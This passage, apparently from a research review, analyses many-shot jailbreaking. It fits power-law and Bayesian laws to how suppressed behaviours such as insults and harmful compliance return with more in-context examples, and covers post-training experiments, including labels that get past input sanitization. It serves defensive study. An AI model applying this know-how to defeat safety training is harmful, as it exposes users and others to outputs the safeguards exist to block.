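Anil and colleagues mention another possible source of a slope of 1, which does not depend on variation among the shots. Attention heads also give some weight to the marker at the start of the text. As shots accumulate, the marker's share of the attention shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the head's output moves from the marker's contribution toward the average of the shots. This would be a steady change from a default to the pattern in the examples, which is closer to what the experiments found.

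Measured slopes mostly do not match the toy model. For prohibited requests, Claude 2.0's NLL stayed between about 560 and 400 from 1 to 64 shots. If the floor is zero, the slope is at most about 0.08, whereas a slope of 1 would have cut the NLL 64-fold. The slope Ackerman and Panickssery measured for insults on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is less than 0.05, whichever logarithm they used. For personality questions, the slope appears to be steeper than 1. The plotted NLLs reach about 0.001 at roughly 128 shots, and a curve that fell there from 1 would have a slope of about 1.4.

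A large floor could partly fix the toy model. With F = 397 and C = 163, a curve with a slope of 1 also falls from 560 to 400 over 64 shots. But nearly 90% of that fall would happen in the first eight shots, and the curve would then be almost flat. That is hard to reconcile with the straight lines that Anil and colleagues plotted, or with success rates that climbed most between 16 and 128 shots. They also found steeper slopes for larger models, whereas the toy model gives the same slope for every model. They left testing the mechanism to future work.

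Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model cannot capture the real mechanism, because it predicts a curve that levels off only at many shots, while the better-fitting curves also level off at few shots. This objection is fair against the averaging argument but not against the start-marker argument, because the start marker's influence is finite even with no shots. Chen and colleagues propose instead that the shots affect the network somewhat like a small fine-tuning step, though the weights do not change.

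When the slope is shallow, as it is for long answers, a behavior can return after only a small fall in NLL. With a slope of 0.03 and no floor, 33 shots lower the NLL by just 10%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from insulting almost nobody to insulting nearly everyone within 48 shots. Because so much of a long answer's NLL reflects its wording, the slope of the total NLL alone is a poor guide to how soon the behavior returns.

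### Few shots and the bounded power law

The plain power law fails at small n. At zero shots it gives an infinite NLL, which would mean that the model could never produce the behavior unprompted. Real models give it some probability, and their curves often start out nearly flat before they begin to fall. Anil and colleagues therefore proposed a bounded power law with one more parameter, n_c:

NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + F

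At zero shots this equals C + F, so C now describes a model that has seen no examples. The curve changes form at roughly n_c. Well beyond that point, the 1 in the brackets hardly matters and the curve becomes an ordinary power law. With C = 5, α = 0.8, F = 0 and n_c = 10, the NLL is 5 at zero shots, 4.6 at one, 3.8 at four, 2.9 at ten and 0.7 at a hundred. A straight line fitted to the first four shots on log-log axes would badly underestimate the eventual slope.

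The threshold becomes

n* = n_c · [(C / (L − F))^(1/α) − 1]

which is about 109 shots in this example. Doubling C raises it to about 273, or 2.5 times, close to the 2.4 times of the plain law. Doubling n_c doubles the threshold, whatever the slope.

Anil and colleagues tested the bounded law on four sizes of model from a family older than Claude 2.0's, using the questions about psychopathy. It fitted accurately even at small n, though they acknowledged that the extra parameter might explain the better fit. A further version of the law treats model size as a second variable. Arora and colleagues note that the bounded law was proposed without theoretical justification and is almost identical to an ordinary S-shaped logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of n.

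Such a curve can arise simply from averaging over questions, without involving attention. Suppose the NLL for each question falls exponentially, as C · e^(−rn), with a rate r that varies among questions. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, the average over all questions is exactly the bounded power law with no floor. No individual question then follows a power law, and α describes the spread of rates among the questions.

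*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar pattern in repeated independent attempts at the same problem, including attempts to jailbreak models. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the same measure for the average success rate fell as a power law. Repeated attempts are not shots, so this does not show that the curves for suppressed behaviors arise the same way. It does mean that a straight line through averaged data is weak evidence about what happens on any one question. Researchers could test this directly by plotting the NLL separately for each question, using the values they already compute to get the average.

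## The Bayesian law: prior, evidence and knowledge

Arora and colleagues derived a law whose constants correspond to three possible effects of training. Training may make a behavior less likely at the outset, weaken the effect of each example, or remove the model's ability to produce the behavior. The constants of a power law describe only the shape of a curve, so a developer can't use them to tell which of these effects occurred. The new law builds on an earlier idea about what a language model does when it reads examples.

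### Working out where a prompt came from

Suppose a model has trained on thousands of short biographies, which usually give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the later sentences of such a page, the model has to infer from the earlier ones that it is reading a biography. Now someone prompts it with "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Ordinary pages don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, but the prompt still resembles a biography more than a recipe or a court record, so a model that recognizes this will continue with "Polish".

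Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this example in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A later survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They assume that a hidden concept, such as "biography", lies behind each training document and determines how one word follows another. Arora and colleagues call it a task. The probability of an answer is then an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

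P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The weight P(task | prompt) is the posterior, which equals the prior before the model has read any examples. Under Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies a task's weight by the probability of that example under the task, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the model's most probable answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows. If an average example is less probable under a rival task than under the true one by a factor of e^(−g), the rival's relative weight after n examples is about e^(−gn), which approaches zero. For this to happen, the two tasks' predictions, compared over all the tokens of an example, must differ by more than a penalty for the unnatural jumps between examples. Longer examples meet this condition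 more easily because they contain more tokens that distinguish the tasks.

The theorem also requires that the true task appeared in the model's training and has a prior above zero. Xie and colleagues tested this requirement with GINC, a synthetic dataset they generated from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emit a token at each step. Small networks trained on GINC became more accurate as prompts included more examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five other hidden Markov models that were not in the training data, which suggests that, in this setting at least, examples could only select tasks the model already knew.

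### From Bayes' theorem to a curve

Two tasks are enough to model a suppressed behavior. Let T+ be an assistant that insults users and T− an assistant that stays polite. Their priors, ρ+ and ρ−, add up to one, and post-training has presumably made ρ+ small. Let P+ and P− be the probabilities that T+ and T− assign to the same insulting example.

After n examples, Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two tasks:

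P(T+ | n examples) / P(T− | n examples) = (ρ+ / ρ−) × (P+ / P−)^n

The probability of another insult is P+ times the posterior of T+ plus P− times the posterior of T−. Substituting the posteriors gives

p(n) = [ρ+ (P+)^(n+1) + ρ− (P−)^(n+1)] / [ρ+ (P+)^n + ρ− (P−)^n]

Arora and colleagues then replace n with κn, where κ is the learning efficiency, a constant fitted to the data. A real model reads token by token and may learn more or less from an example than one full update would suggest. The final law is

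p(n) = [ρ+ (P+)^(κn+1) + ρ− (P−)^(κn+1)] / [ρ+ (P+)^(κn) + ρ− (P−)^(κn)]

The same law is easier to read in another form. Define the evidence per shot as g = κ ln(P+/P−), measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Then

p(n) = P− + (P+ − P−) / (1 + (ρ−/ρ+) e^(−gn))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from near P− to P+. The prior sets the curve's horizontal position, the evidence per shot sets its steepness, and P+ sets its upper limit. P+ is the knowledge in this section's title. If a model cannot produce the behavior even when it assigns probability 1 to the prompt calling for it, P+ is low, and adding examples cannot raise p(n) above it. The power law's floor F corresponds to −ln P+.

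The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical. Otherwise, the probability of the whole prompt would not reduce to a simple power of P+ or P−, and the formula would need an average over every possible prompt. Arora and colleagues note that other laws for average behavior, including the power law, make the same assumption, but it can still distort the constants. Suppose T+ gives every example a probability of 0.9, while T− gives 0.9 to half of them, which a polite assistant might well have written, and 0.01 to the rest. The average of P− is 0.455, so the formula puts the evidence per shot at ln(0.9/0.455), or 0.68 nats. The true average is 2.25 nats, because the formula underweights the examples that are unlikely under T−. A fit would make up the difference by setting κ to about 3.3 even if the model were a perfect Bayesian reasoner, so κ reflects both the model's efficiency and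 the variety of the examples.

The law also doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but Xie and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples changed a small network's accuracy by 10 to 40%. In some of their settings, accuracy first fell as they added examples and then recovered with more, whereas the two-task law's prediction can only rise when P+ is greater than P−.

### What it costs to suppress a behavior

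The two tasks are equally probable when the odds equal one. Setting (ρ+/ρ−) e^(gn) = 1 and solving for n gives the shot threshold:

n* = ln(ρ−/ρ+) / (κ ln(P+/P−))

The numerator is the prior log-odds that training gave the polite assistant over the insulting one, and the denominator is how much each shot reduces them. At 0.1 nats per shot, each example multiplies the odds of the insulting assistant by about 1.1. The table shows how many shots it takes at that rate for the insulting assistant's posterior to reach three levels.

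| Prior of the suppressed task | 10% | 50% (n*) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 116 | 138 | 160 |
| 10⁻¹² | 254 | 276 | 298 |

Each tenfold reduction in the prior adds 23 shots to the number needed to reach a given probability, however small the prior already is. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 44 shots in every row, so stronger suppression delays the rise without making it more gradual. The same logarithm appears in the theorem by Wei and colleagues, which gives a sufficient number of examples. The number here is exact, but it assumes identical examples.

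By contrast, cutting the evidence per shot to 0.01 nats makes every threshold in the table ten times as large. If both assistants assigned the examples the same probability, the evidence per shot would be zero and the behavior would never return.

Under the power law, overcoming the same suppression takes many more examples. To compare the two laws, we can treat the starting level C as minus the logarithm of the prior, though this is only approximate because C describes the curve at one shot. The thresholds below are for a yes/no answer and assume no floor.

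| Prior | Bayesian, 0.1 nats | Power law, α = 0.8 | Power law, α = 0.4 | Power law, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 46 | 11 | 110 | 13,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 138 | 42 | 1,800 | 3.1 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 276 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |

Lowering the prior from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles C. This adds 138 shots to the threshold under the Bayesian law. Under the power law, it multiplies the threshold by 2.4 at the steepest slope and by 32 at the shallowest. Each further round of training to lower the prior therefore gains a developer little if the Bayesian law holds, but the same training could put the threshold beyond any context window if a shallow power law holds.

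Two details affect how these thresholds should be read. The formula gives the point where the posterior is one half, and the behavior itself is then at (P+ + P−)/2. If P+ is 0.6 and P− is near zero, that is only 30%. For the behavior to reach a level q, the number of shots is

n*(q) = [ln(ρ−/ρ+) + ln((q − P−)/(P+ − q))] / g

which has a solution only if q lies between P− and P+.

The probability with no shots is also a poor guide to the prior. It equals ρ+P+ + ρ−P−, so if the polite assistant insults one user in a thousand, the starting rate is about 0.1% whether the insulting assistant's prior is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹². We can distinguish the two priors only by the number of shots needed to bring out the insults.

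### Fitting the law to artificial text

Arora and colleagues tested the law on small networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained the networks on their own version of GINC, which draws equal shares of its text from five hidden Markov models, so the true prior for each source was one fifth. Each test prompt was a series of short runs of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, all from the same source, and they recorded the probability the network gave the correct last token of each run. Networks with one or two layers did not learn from the examples, so they averaged the results over networks with 3, 4, 8, 12 and 16 layers.

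Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The error is the typical gap between the fitted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability, so an error of 0.05 means the fit is typically off by about 5%. For five sources, the general version of the Bayesian law needs 31 constants, because each source assigns a separate probability to text from each of the others. Most of these constants have no direct counterpart in the data. Arora and colleagues reduced the number to 16 by giving each source a single probability for all text that is not its own.

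The table gives each law's error when they fitted it to the whole curve, and its error on the rest of the curve when they fitted it to only the first part. The last two columns average the results they list for each network size.

| Law | Constants | Whole curve | First 5% | First 10% | First 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0572 | 0.0356 |
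| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0611 | 0.0354 |
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0439 | 0.0347 |
| Bayesian, all constants free | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 | – | – |

The laws fitted the whole curve almost equally well, with the Bayesian law marginally the worst. But when fitted to only the first 5% of points, the Bayesian law predicted the rest of the curve best. The version with 31 constants fitted the whole curve about as well as any law but predicted worst, probably because it had fitted noise in the early points.

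But the Bayesian law's lead depends on how many points are used and how the constants are reduced. With the first 10% of points, the plain power law did better on average, and the Bayesian law was best only for the 3- and 4-layer networks. Arora and colleagues also tried another reduction scheme with 16 constants, and its error from the first 5% was 0.0603, close to the power law's 0.0621.

The fitted constants made sense, which is more distinctive evidence for the law because a power law has no constants that can be checked this way. The estimated priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and came closer to equal when the examples were longer. The learning efficiency κ also rose with example length, as Xie and colleagues' theory suggests. But this check covers only an easy case. With a prior of one fifth, the log odds against a source are ln 4, or 1.4 nats. For a suppressed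 behavior with a prior of 10⁻⁶, they are 13.8 nats, and a law that recovers the smaller value may not recover the larger one.

### Seven real models

The same comparison on real models was inconclusive. Arora and colleagues used seven instruct models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave each model six sets of questions: two tests of reasoning and everyday knowledge, three personality tests, and a new set of harmful requests. For each set they built 50 prompts that filled the context window, and they dropped the last tenth of each window because many models got worse near the end. They also fitted the law to networks they had fine-tuned and to a Llama base model, to see which constants post-training changes.

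The average errors were 0.1628 for the Bayesian law, 0.1599 for the logistic curve, 0.1637 for the bounded power law and 0.1675 for the plain power law. Most differences were not statistically significant, though the logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian law appears to be an exception.

The errors behind these averages differed greatly between the sets of questions. On the personality tests, both the Bayesian law and the power law missed by about 5% on average. On the harmful requests, the average error was 62% for the Bayesian law and 66% for the power law, and that one set of questions accounts for nearly two thirds of the Bayesian law's total error. Part of the reason is that the researchers measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase that signals compliance. When a model rarely uses that phrase, even a small miss is large relative to the average probability. For Gemma 2B,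 the error was larger than the average probability. So this experiment offers little support for any of the laws on the behavior that safety training most clearly aims to suppress.

The context windows were also short, at 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens, so the tests can't show which law holds at thousands of shots, where the laws' predictions differ most. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behavior of real language models is compatible with the Bayesian account, but they don't claim to have proved that the models reason this way, because other laws fit equally well.

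### When later shots carry less evidence

In the Bayesian law every shot carries the same evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* relaxes this. Its law for the odds of the suppressed persona is

ln(odds) = ln(ρ+/ρ−) + γ n^(1−α)

where γ sets the strength of the evidence and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 this is the Bayesian law again, with γ as the evidence per shot. With a larger α, each shot adds less than the one before. The discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). It follows from supposing that the NLL of the nth example approaches its floor as n^(−α), and adding up that distance over all the examples so far. The law therefore takes the power law as an input and does not explain it.

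The threshold becomes

n* = (ln(ρ−/ρ+) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

and the cost of suppression is no longer a fixed number of shots for each factor of ten. Suppose α is 0.5 and a prior of 10⁻² again gives 46 shots. A prior of 10⁻⁶ then gives about 415 shots rather than 138, and 10⁻¹² gives about 1,660 rather than 276.

The paper's experiments also changed the prior directly, which Arora and colleagues could do with real models only by comparing one with another. The experiments used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. In the theory, steering with strength m adds a constant, a·m, to the log prior odds and does not change the evidence, so it should shift the whole curve predictably toward fewer or more shots.

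The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of personality questions, with 0 to 128 in-context examples and 33 steering strengths. At moderate strengths, the curves moved as predicted. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for thresholds. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the threshold correlations were 0.91 and 0.97. With very strong steering, the curves stopped following the predictions and the answers drifted toward chance.

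The researchers calculated these correlations on steering strengths they had held out of the fit, but they did not hold out any prompt lengths. The law can therefore fill in the curve for a strength left out of the fit, which is good evidence that steering acts like a change of prior. Whether it can predict behavior at 1,000 shots from measurements up to 128 remains untested. *Belief Dynamics* also used yes/no questions on which models reach nearly 100% within 128 shots, so its data included no thresholds far beyond that range.

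*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same threshold formula for a task unrelated to safety, in which models learn the structure of a graph from examples. It also proposes that more complex hypotheses have lower priors, so a model needs more context before adopting them. If the same were true of personas, a simple character such as "always answers rudely" would return after fewer shots than one with many exceptions, even if the examples fitted both equally well.

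### How both laws can hold

The Bayesian law and the power law predict different behavior after the threshold. Under the Bayesian law, the gap between p(n) and its limit decays exponentially with the number of shots. At 0.1 nats per shot, 23 more shots cut the gap to a tenth. Under a power law with a slope of 0.8, cutting the NLL's distance from its floor to a tenth requires increasing the number of shots about 18-fold. Yet both laws have fitted the same data about equally well.

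The averaging effect described earlier, in which exponential decay on each question adds up to a bounded power law, can produce this situation. The calculation is not in any of the papers discussed here, though it uses a standard mathematical result. If the decay rates r follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b, their density is b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a), and averaging the decay over all questions gives

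∫ [b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a)] × e^(−rn) dr = b^a / (b + n)^a = (1 + n/b)^(−a)

The slope α of the bounded power law is therefore a, and n_c is b.

In the earlier example of a bounded power law (C = 5, α = 0.8, n_c = 10 and no floor), the average NLL fell to 0.69 at about 109 shots. In the gamma picture, half the questions reach 0.69 within 39 shots, and three quarters reach it by 109. A small group of questions that need many more shots keeps the average high. Between 39 and 109 shots, a tester who relied on the average NLL would conclude that the model was still suppressing the behavior, although the behavior had already returned on most questions.

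Exponential decay only approximates the Bayesian law. If P+ is close to one and P− is small enough to ignore, the law gives an NLL of ln(1 + (ρ−/ρ+) e^(−gn)). This falls linearly, by g per shot, until the threshold, and only then decays exponentially. If the evidence is gamma-distributed, the average NLL no longer exactly follows the bounded power law, but it still falls as n^(−a) at large n.

The number of extra shots needed to overcome suppression then depends on which average a researcher takes. Suppose that g follows the same gamma distribution and every question has the same prior. When the prior drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the number of shots at which half the questions have passed their thresholds doubles, from about 280 to 550. The number at which the average NLL reaches 0.69 rises nearly fivefold, from about 3,000 to about 14,500. Every question obeys the Bayesian law and needs the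 same additional evidence for each factor of ten by which the prior falls. The increase beyond doubling comes entirely from averaging NLLs, which gives great weight to the questions where the suppressed answer is still very improbable.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found the same averaging effect for repeated attempts at a problem and proved when it occurs. The average curve follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of very hard problems follows one too, with the density of success probabilities p behaving like p^(b−1) near zero. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B Instruct complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard problems, and its average curve fell faster than any power law.

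For shots, the equivalent condition is that some questions have almost no evidence per shot. If every question had at least 0.01 nats per shot, the average NLL would follow a power law for a while and then fall exponentially. Extrapolating the power law would overestimate how many shots the last questions need. If the examples gave no evidence on 10% of questions and C were 5, the average NLL would instead level off at 0.5. That would look like a floor for the whole behavior, even though the behavior had returned completely on the other 90%.

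Whether real shot curves arise this way is an open question. *Belief Dynamics* reports that its law fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses. If each question followed its own Bayesian curve and only the averages were distorted, one might expect the law to fit individual responses better. But individual measurements are noisier, and the law's discount on later shots could be absorbing some of the variation between questions.

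## What post-training changes in the curve

Post-training can lower the model's prior on the behavior, reduce the evidence each shot provides, or damage the model's knowledge of the behavior, and each change affects the shot curve differently.

Suppose a model gives the insulting assistant a prior of 1 in 100, gains 0.1 nats from each insulting example, and would insult 95% of the time if it were certain that the prompt called for insults. The table gives the probability of an insult under the Bayesian law for this model and for three others that each differ from it in one quantity.

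| Shots | Original model | Prior of 10⁻⁶ | Evidence of 0.02 nats | Ceiling of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 57% | 0.01% | 3% | 6% |
| 100 | 95% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| 200 | 95% | 95% | 34% | 10% |
| 400 | 95% | 95% | 92% | 10% |

A lower prior only delays the rise, weaker evidence per shot delays it and makes it more gradual, and lost knowledge lowers the ceiling. In the law, the ceiling P+ also enters the evidence per shot, so a real loss of knowledge would slow the rise too. The behavior stays rare at any prompt length only if training removes the knowledge or reduces the evidence per shot to zero.

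The power law's constants match these quantities loosely. A lower prior mostly raises the starting level C, weaker evidence mostly lowers the slope α, and lost knowledge raises the floor F. But a lower prior also flattens the line on logarithmic axes, because it adds a roughly fixed amount to the NLL at every prompt length below the threshold. For example, an NLL that falls from 100 to 90 between 1 and 32 shots has a slope of 0.030. If the NLL is 40 higher throughout, it falls from 140 to 130 and the slope is 0.021, although the examples lower it by the same amount.

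Prior and knowledge are also hard to separate when the prompts are short. Well before the threshold, p(n) is approximately ρ+ × P+ × e^(gn), where g is the evidence per shot, so only the product of the prior ρ+ and the ceiling P+ matters. At 0.1 nats per shot, a model with a prior of 10⁻⁶ and a ceiling of 90% has nearly the same curve for the first 80 shots as one with a prior of 10⁻⁵ and a ceiling of 9%. Measurements that stop there can't distinguish a behavior that will return from one that mostly won't.

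### Ordinary post-training

Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while a model went through standard post-training on dialogues between people and AI assistants. They measured the NLL of insulting replies at five points during supervised fine-tuning, from 10% of the way through to the end, and at five points during reinforcement learning, from 20% to 80% of the way through. For answers about deception they took three points during reinforcement learning. In every case the starting level rose and the slope did not fall. They saw no significant shift in the floor either. (One of their captions has the starting level decreasing, but the same caption says that suppressed answers became less probable with no shots, which requires a rise.)

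This is roughly what a lower prior would produce, though a lower prior alone should also flatten the line a little, as in the example above. The plotted lines have no error bars, and a drop in slope from 0.030 to 0.021 could easily go unnoticed.

The rise in the starting level may also exaggerate how far training had suppressed the insults. The NLL of a fixed answer goes up whenever the model becomes less likely to write that text, and reinforcement learning can cause this for at least one reason unrelated to insults, which is that it can sharpen a model's probabilities across the board. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. The temperature is a number that divides the model's score for each possible next token before the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores. If reinforcement learning had merely acted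 like a lower temperature, every improbable text would have become more improbable, insults included, and raising the temperature again would undo the change.

The team tested whether uniform sharpening explained the rise in NLL during reinforcement learning by measuring the NLL of insults from Claude 2.0 at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. The NLL was lowest at 1.3, but the reduction was small compared with the rise, so uniform sharpening was not the main cause. A best temperature somewhat above 1 is unsurprising because a long reply contains both likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher temperature helps the unlikely ones more than it hurts the likely ones. For example, if a token with a probability of 1% has a single rival, going from a temperature of 1 to 1.3 raises it to 2.8% and lowers the rival from 99% to 97%. The test can't exclude a change that sharpened the model's probabilities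 more in some contexts than in others.

### Training on prompts that contain shots

Ordinary post-training dialogues don't resemble a prompt packed with bad examples, so the slope might have survived only because nothing in the training addressed it. Anil and colleagues therefore trained directly on such prompts, each with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, example answers and final question could each be harmless or harmful, and in all eight combinations the model was trained on an acceptable final answer. They then tested the model with up to 30 examples, three times the training maximum.

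Training on up to about a billion tokens of this data made harmful answers less probable with no shots, which raised the curve's starting level. It left the slope largely unchanged, whether the examples answered harmful questions or gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same result. The team started from a smaller member of the Claude 2.0 family that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and replaced the part of the training mix that normally teaches harmlessness with prompts of up to 10 shots. These prompts could still elicit harmful answers from this model during training, and the reward model would give those answers low scores. The curve's starting level rose over 200 steps, but its slope did not change. Devoting up to half of the mix to such prompts made no qualitative difference.

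For harmless answers, by contrast, the slope of the curve went to zero with enough supervised training. In this test, the examples showed the assistant behaving well, and the curve measured the probability of another good answer. A shifted prior would produce the same result, so it doesn't prove that training can flatten a shot curve. If the model already gives the polite assistant a probability of 99.9%, more polite examples can raise it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A billion tokens of acceptable answers would also have taught the model their usual length and style, leaving the examples little to add. Nothing comparable had happened with harmful answers, because the model never trained on producing them.

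The NLL of the harmless answers rose during reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training included general examples of helpful behavior, which moved the model's writing style away from that of the test answers. If so, the same change in style probably caused part of the rise in the starting level for harmful answers. Subtracting the rise for harmless answers would give a fairer, though rough, estimate of how much training suppressed the harmful answers.

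They did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could do better, but they expected this to be hard to achieve without side effects.

### Small networks with a known history

Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Claude had learned before its post-training, but Arora and colleagues knew what their small networks had learned because they had chosen the training data. They fine-tuned each network on samples from only one of its five artificial sources, the favored one, and refitted the Bayesian law after different amounts of fine-tuning, from 1% to 100% of five passes through the original training data.

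Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior jumped to the favored source rather than shifting gradually, and larger networks needed more data to reach that point. The probabilities the networks gave to correct text from the four neglected sources, which correspond to P+, also fell eventually. Arora and colleagues conclude that smaller amounts of fine-tuning strongly change the prior but not the knowledge, and that larger amounts also harm the knowledge of the neglected sources.

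The lightest fine-tuning amounted to 1% of the original training for the deepest network (16 layers, five passes through its data) and about 0.2% for the shallowest (3 layers, 27 passes). InstructGPT's supervised stage used about 0.13% as much computation as its base model's training, and its reinforcement learning used about 1.6%. If large models behave like these small networks, post-training on that scale would mainly shift the prior, though post-training's share of computation may be much larger today.

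The evidence for the fitted fall in knowledge is weaker than the evidence for the jump in the prior. The networks trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which hold about 90 examples of ten tokens each. If a neglected source's prior was so low that its curve was still rising at the end of the prompt, the fit could not distinguish a low ceiling from a low prior, for the reason given above. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be only a delayed return.

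Arora and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train each network on pairs of samples, a preferred one from the favored source and a rejected one from any of the other four. They used between 0.1% and 10% of five passes' worth of data. This training had broader effects, lowering P+ for all five sources, including the favored one.

The reason is probably the training objective, which depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose both answers start at a probability of 0.5. If the preferred answer falls to 0.25 and the rejected one to 0.005, the gap grows from 0 to 3.9 nats. The loss (with the method's scaling constant set to 1) drops from 0.69 to 0.02, although the preferred answer is now half as likely as before. Other researchers had already documented this failure.

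All four laws fit the curves worse after post-training. The average error was about 0.027 before post-training, 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.084 after preference optimization, with almost no difference among the laws. Some of this increase may come from the error measure, which divides by the average probability, because suppression lowers that average. But Arora and colleagues also found that preference optimization changed the shape of the curve, and that the fits got worse as it continued. The constants are harder to interpret when a law fits badly, so the evidence that preference optimization damages knowledge is less reliable, because it comes from the worst fits.

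### Llama 3.1 8B, before and after

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, by fitting the Bayesian law to both on the six sets of questions described earlier. The instruct model had lower priors on the unsafe behaviors (the harmful requests and the three personality tests), but as examples accumulated, the posterior for those behaviors saturated in both models. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning lowers the prior of harmful behavior without making it harder to learn from examples, and suggested that this may be because instruction tuning uses so little computation compared with pretraining.

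The conclusion rests on one pair of 8-billion-parameter models from one developer, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the result is general. Repeating it on a handful of similar pairs with published base models would be enough to find out.

The saturated posterior is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in the Bayesian law any positive evidence per shot eventually drives the posterior to one. A fitted posterior that approaches one is therefore partly a result of the formula, and it is informative only to the extent that the behavior itself leveled off within the tested prompts, which were at most about 8,000 tokens long. The law did fit the instruct model comparatively well, with an average error of 6.9%, the lowest of the seven instruct models, though that average covers all six sets of questions and not only the harmful requests.

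The raw curves also show that instruction tuning changed more than the prior. The instruct model generally learned better from examples than the base model, except on the harmful requests. The base model also performed worse as its prompts grew longer, which makes it an awkward baseline.

Studies that undo safety training by changing the weights suggest that the knowledge behind suppressed behaviors survives. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, some researchers regard safety fine-tuning as a wrapper that suppresses a model's capabilities without removing them. Further training on unrelated tasks can bring the suppressed behavior back, sometimes by accident. The review also describes an exception, in which 6.9-billion-parameter language models that had received their safety training during pretraining still resisted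 malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This suggests that safety training can change what a model can do if it starts early enough. These findings are indirect evidence about shot curves, because fine-tuning and in-context examples test a model in different ways.

### A study in which the slope did change

In the experiments so far, post-training mainly moved the prior. In an April 2025 study, however, Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts full of bad examples, as Anil and colleagues had done with Claude, and the slope fell. In most tests it reached zero or changed sign.

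*Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, an earlier post on the AI Alignment Forum, described an attempt to reduce the slope after standard fine-tuning had failed to do so. The experiments added a small fixed vector to every token to mark who had written it. Ackerman and Panickssery tried such vectors too, but could not reliably do better with them than with fine-tuning alone.

Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking. A company that hosts a model can strip these tokens from anything a user types, a step called input sanitization, so a made-up dialogue inside the user's message has to use ordinary text as labels. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on dialogues that were half with the standard tokens and half with substitute labels. In every case they trained the model to break the pattern at the end, by refusing a harmful question or answering a harmless one politely.

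The training set was small, at about 4,000 examples, and the model went through it once. It drew on the insults from the 2024 study and the first of the three sets of harmful requests, with 8 to 65 shots of insults or 8 to 49 of harmful answers. It also included ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples. The trained model took the same tests as the original, with up to 48 shots. Sets 2 and 3 of the harmful requests were not used in training.

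The table gives the slopes of the fitted lines with their intervals. The slopes appear to be the change in NLL per token each time the number of shots doubles, so a negative slope means that harmful answers become more probable as shots accumulate.

| Test | Original model | Original, substitute labels | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, substitute labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.056 (−0.059 to −0.053) | −0.046 (−0.049 to −0.044) | −0.029 (−0.034 to −0.023) | −0.033 (−0.036 to −0.030) |
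| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.032 (−0.036 to −0.028) | −0.011 (−0.015 to −0.008) | 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) | 0.010 (0.007 to 0.012) |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.036 (−0.039 to −0.033) | −0.025 (−0.029 to −0.021) | 0.006 (0.004 to 0.008) | 0.003 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Insults | −0.057 (−0.062 to −0.052) | −0.062 (−0.067 to −0.058) | 0.003 (−0.001 to 0.007) | 0.027 (0.020 to 0.034) |

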